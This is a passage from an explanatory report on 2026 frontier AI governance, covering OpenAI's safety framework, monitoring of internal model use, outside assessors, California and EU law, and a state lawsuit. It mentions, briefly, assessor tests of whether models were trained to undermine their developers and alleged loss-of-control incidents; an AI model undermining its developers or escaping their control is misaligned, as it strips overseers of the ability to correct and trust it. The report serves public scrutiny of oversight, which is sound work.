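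Ziosi and colleagues aim to set an agenda for others, so they propose no solutions. Their paper is good evidence that researchers consider the matter unsettled, but it does not show that any particular release was unsafe.

### Flexibility and who controls it

Developers have a good argument against fixing every condition in advance, because nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. OpenAI's experience supports this. Before the summer of 2026, it concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and left out some other jobs in which models used tools. After a serious incident in July, it extended the monitoring within weeks, although this took a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. A company that needed an outsider's consent for every change might have taken longer.

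Flexibility also allowed OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over a failure unrelated to the dangerous capabilities covered by the framework. In this case at least, OpenAI abided by a condition that it had set and judged itself.

Stelling and colleagues describe a drawback of this freedom. Most companies promise that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, or will take them "as appropriate", so an outsider can't predict what a company will decide or show afterwards that it broke a promise. Some companies have revised their policies to weaken earlier commitments without explaining why. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model. If every company did this, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

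Caution can also put a laboratory at a disadvantage to its competitors. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but noted that it strengthened Anthropic's position, and suggested that Anthropic hold back its own next large models in return. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have shelved the model if it had not had another strong one on sale.

The argument for speed mainly supports the freedom to tighten a condition, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. A developer could keep that freedom and still need someone else's agreement, or at least a published reason and a waiting period, before loosening a condition. Such a rule would have allowed every pause of 2026, but it would have affected the decision to widen access to Astra's cyber functions, where a mistake could do the most harm.

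### What auditors and the law require

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI links the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it promised independent assessment of its safety controls.

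Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

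Critics object that the assessors lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to make them deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The restrictions matter because engineers who disagree with a decision are often the best source of doubts about it, as the Challenger inquiry found. Even with full access, the assessors would only report their findings, and OpenAI would still decide what to release.

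Legal duties mostly concern the framework itself. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. A company that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may therefore encourage vague commitments, because a promise to re-evaluate a model "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to do so by 1 March.

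The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. This requirement is stronger in one respect, because someone other than the developer wrote the criteria. Neither law gives an outsider a vote on a particular release.

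In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for these duties, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers risk assessment, model reports and incident response. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an application of the older framework to legal requirements. The company has to review the document at least once every 12 months and update it if a model's capabilities change materially, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A yearly review of a document is a poor substitute for a re-evaluation date, because OpenAI could release and replace a model before any review is due. It released GPT-6 Astra in September and had planned its successor for October.

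Courts may examine individual decisions instead. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that 80 incidents showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If the case goes to trial, the company's records of what it knew and why it went ahead will probably be important evidence for both sides.
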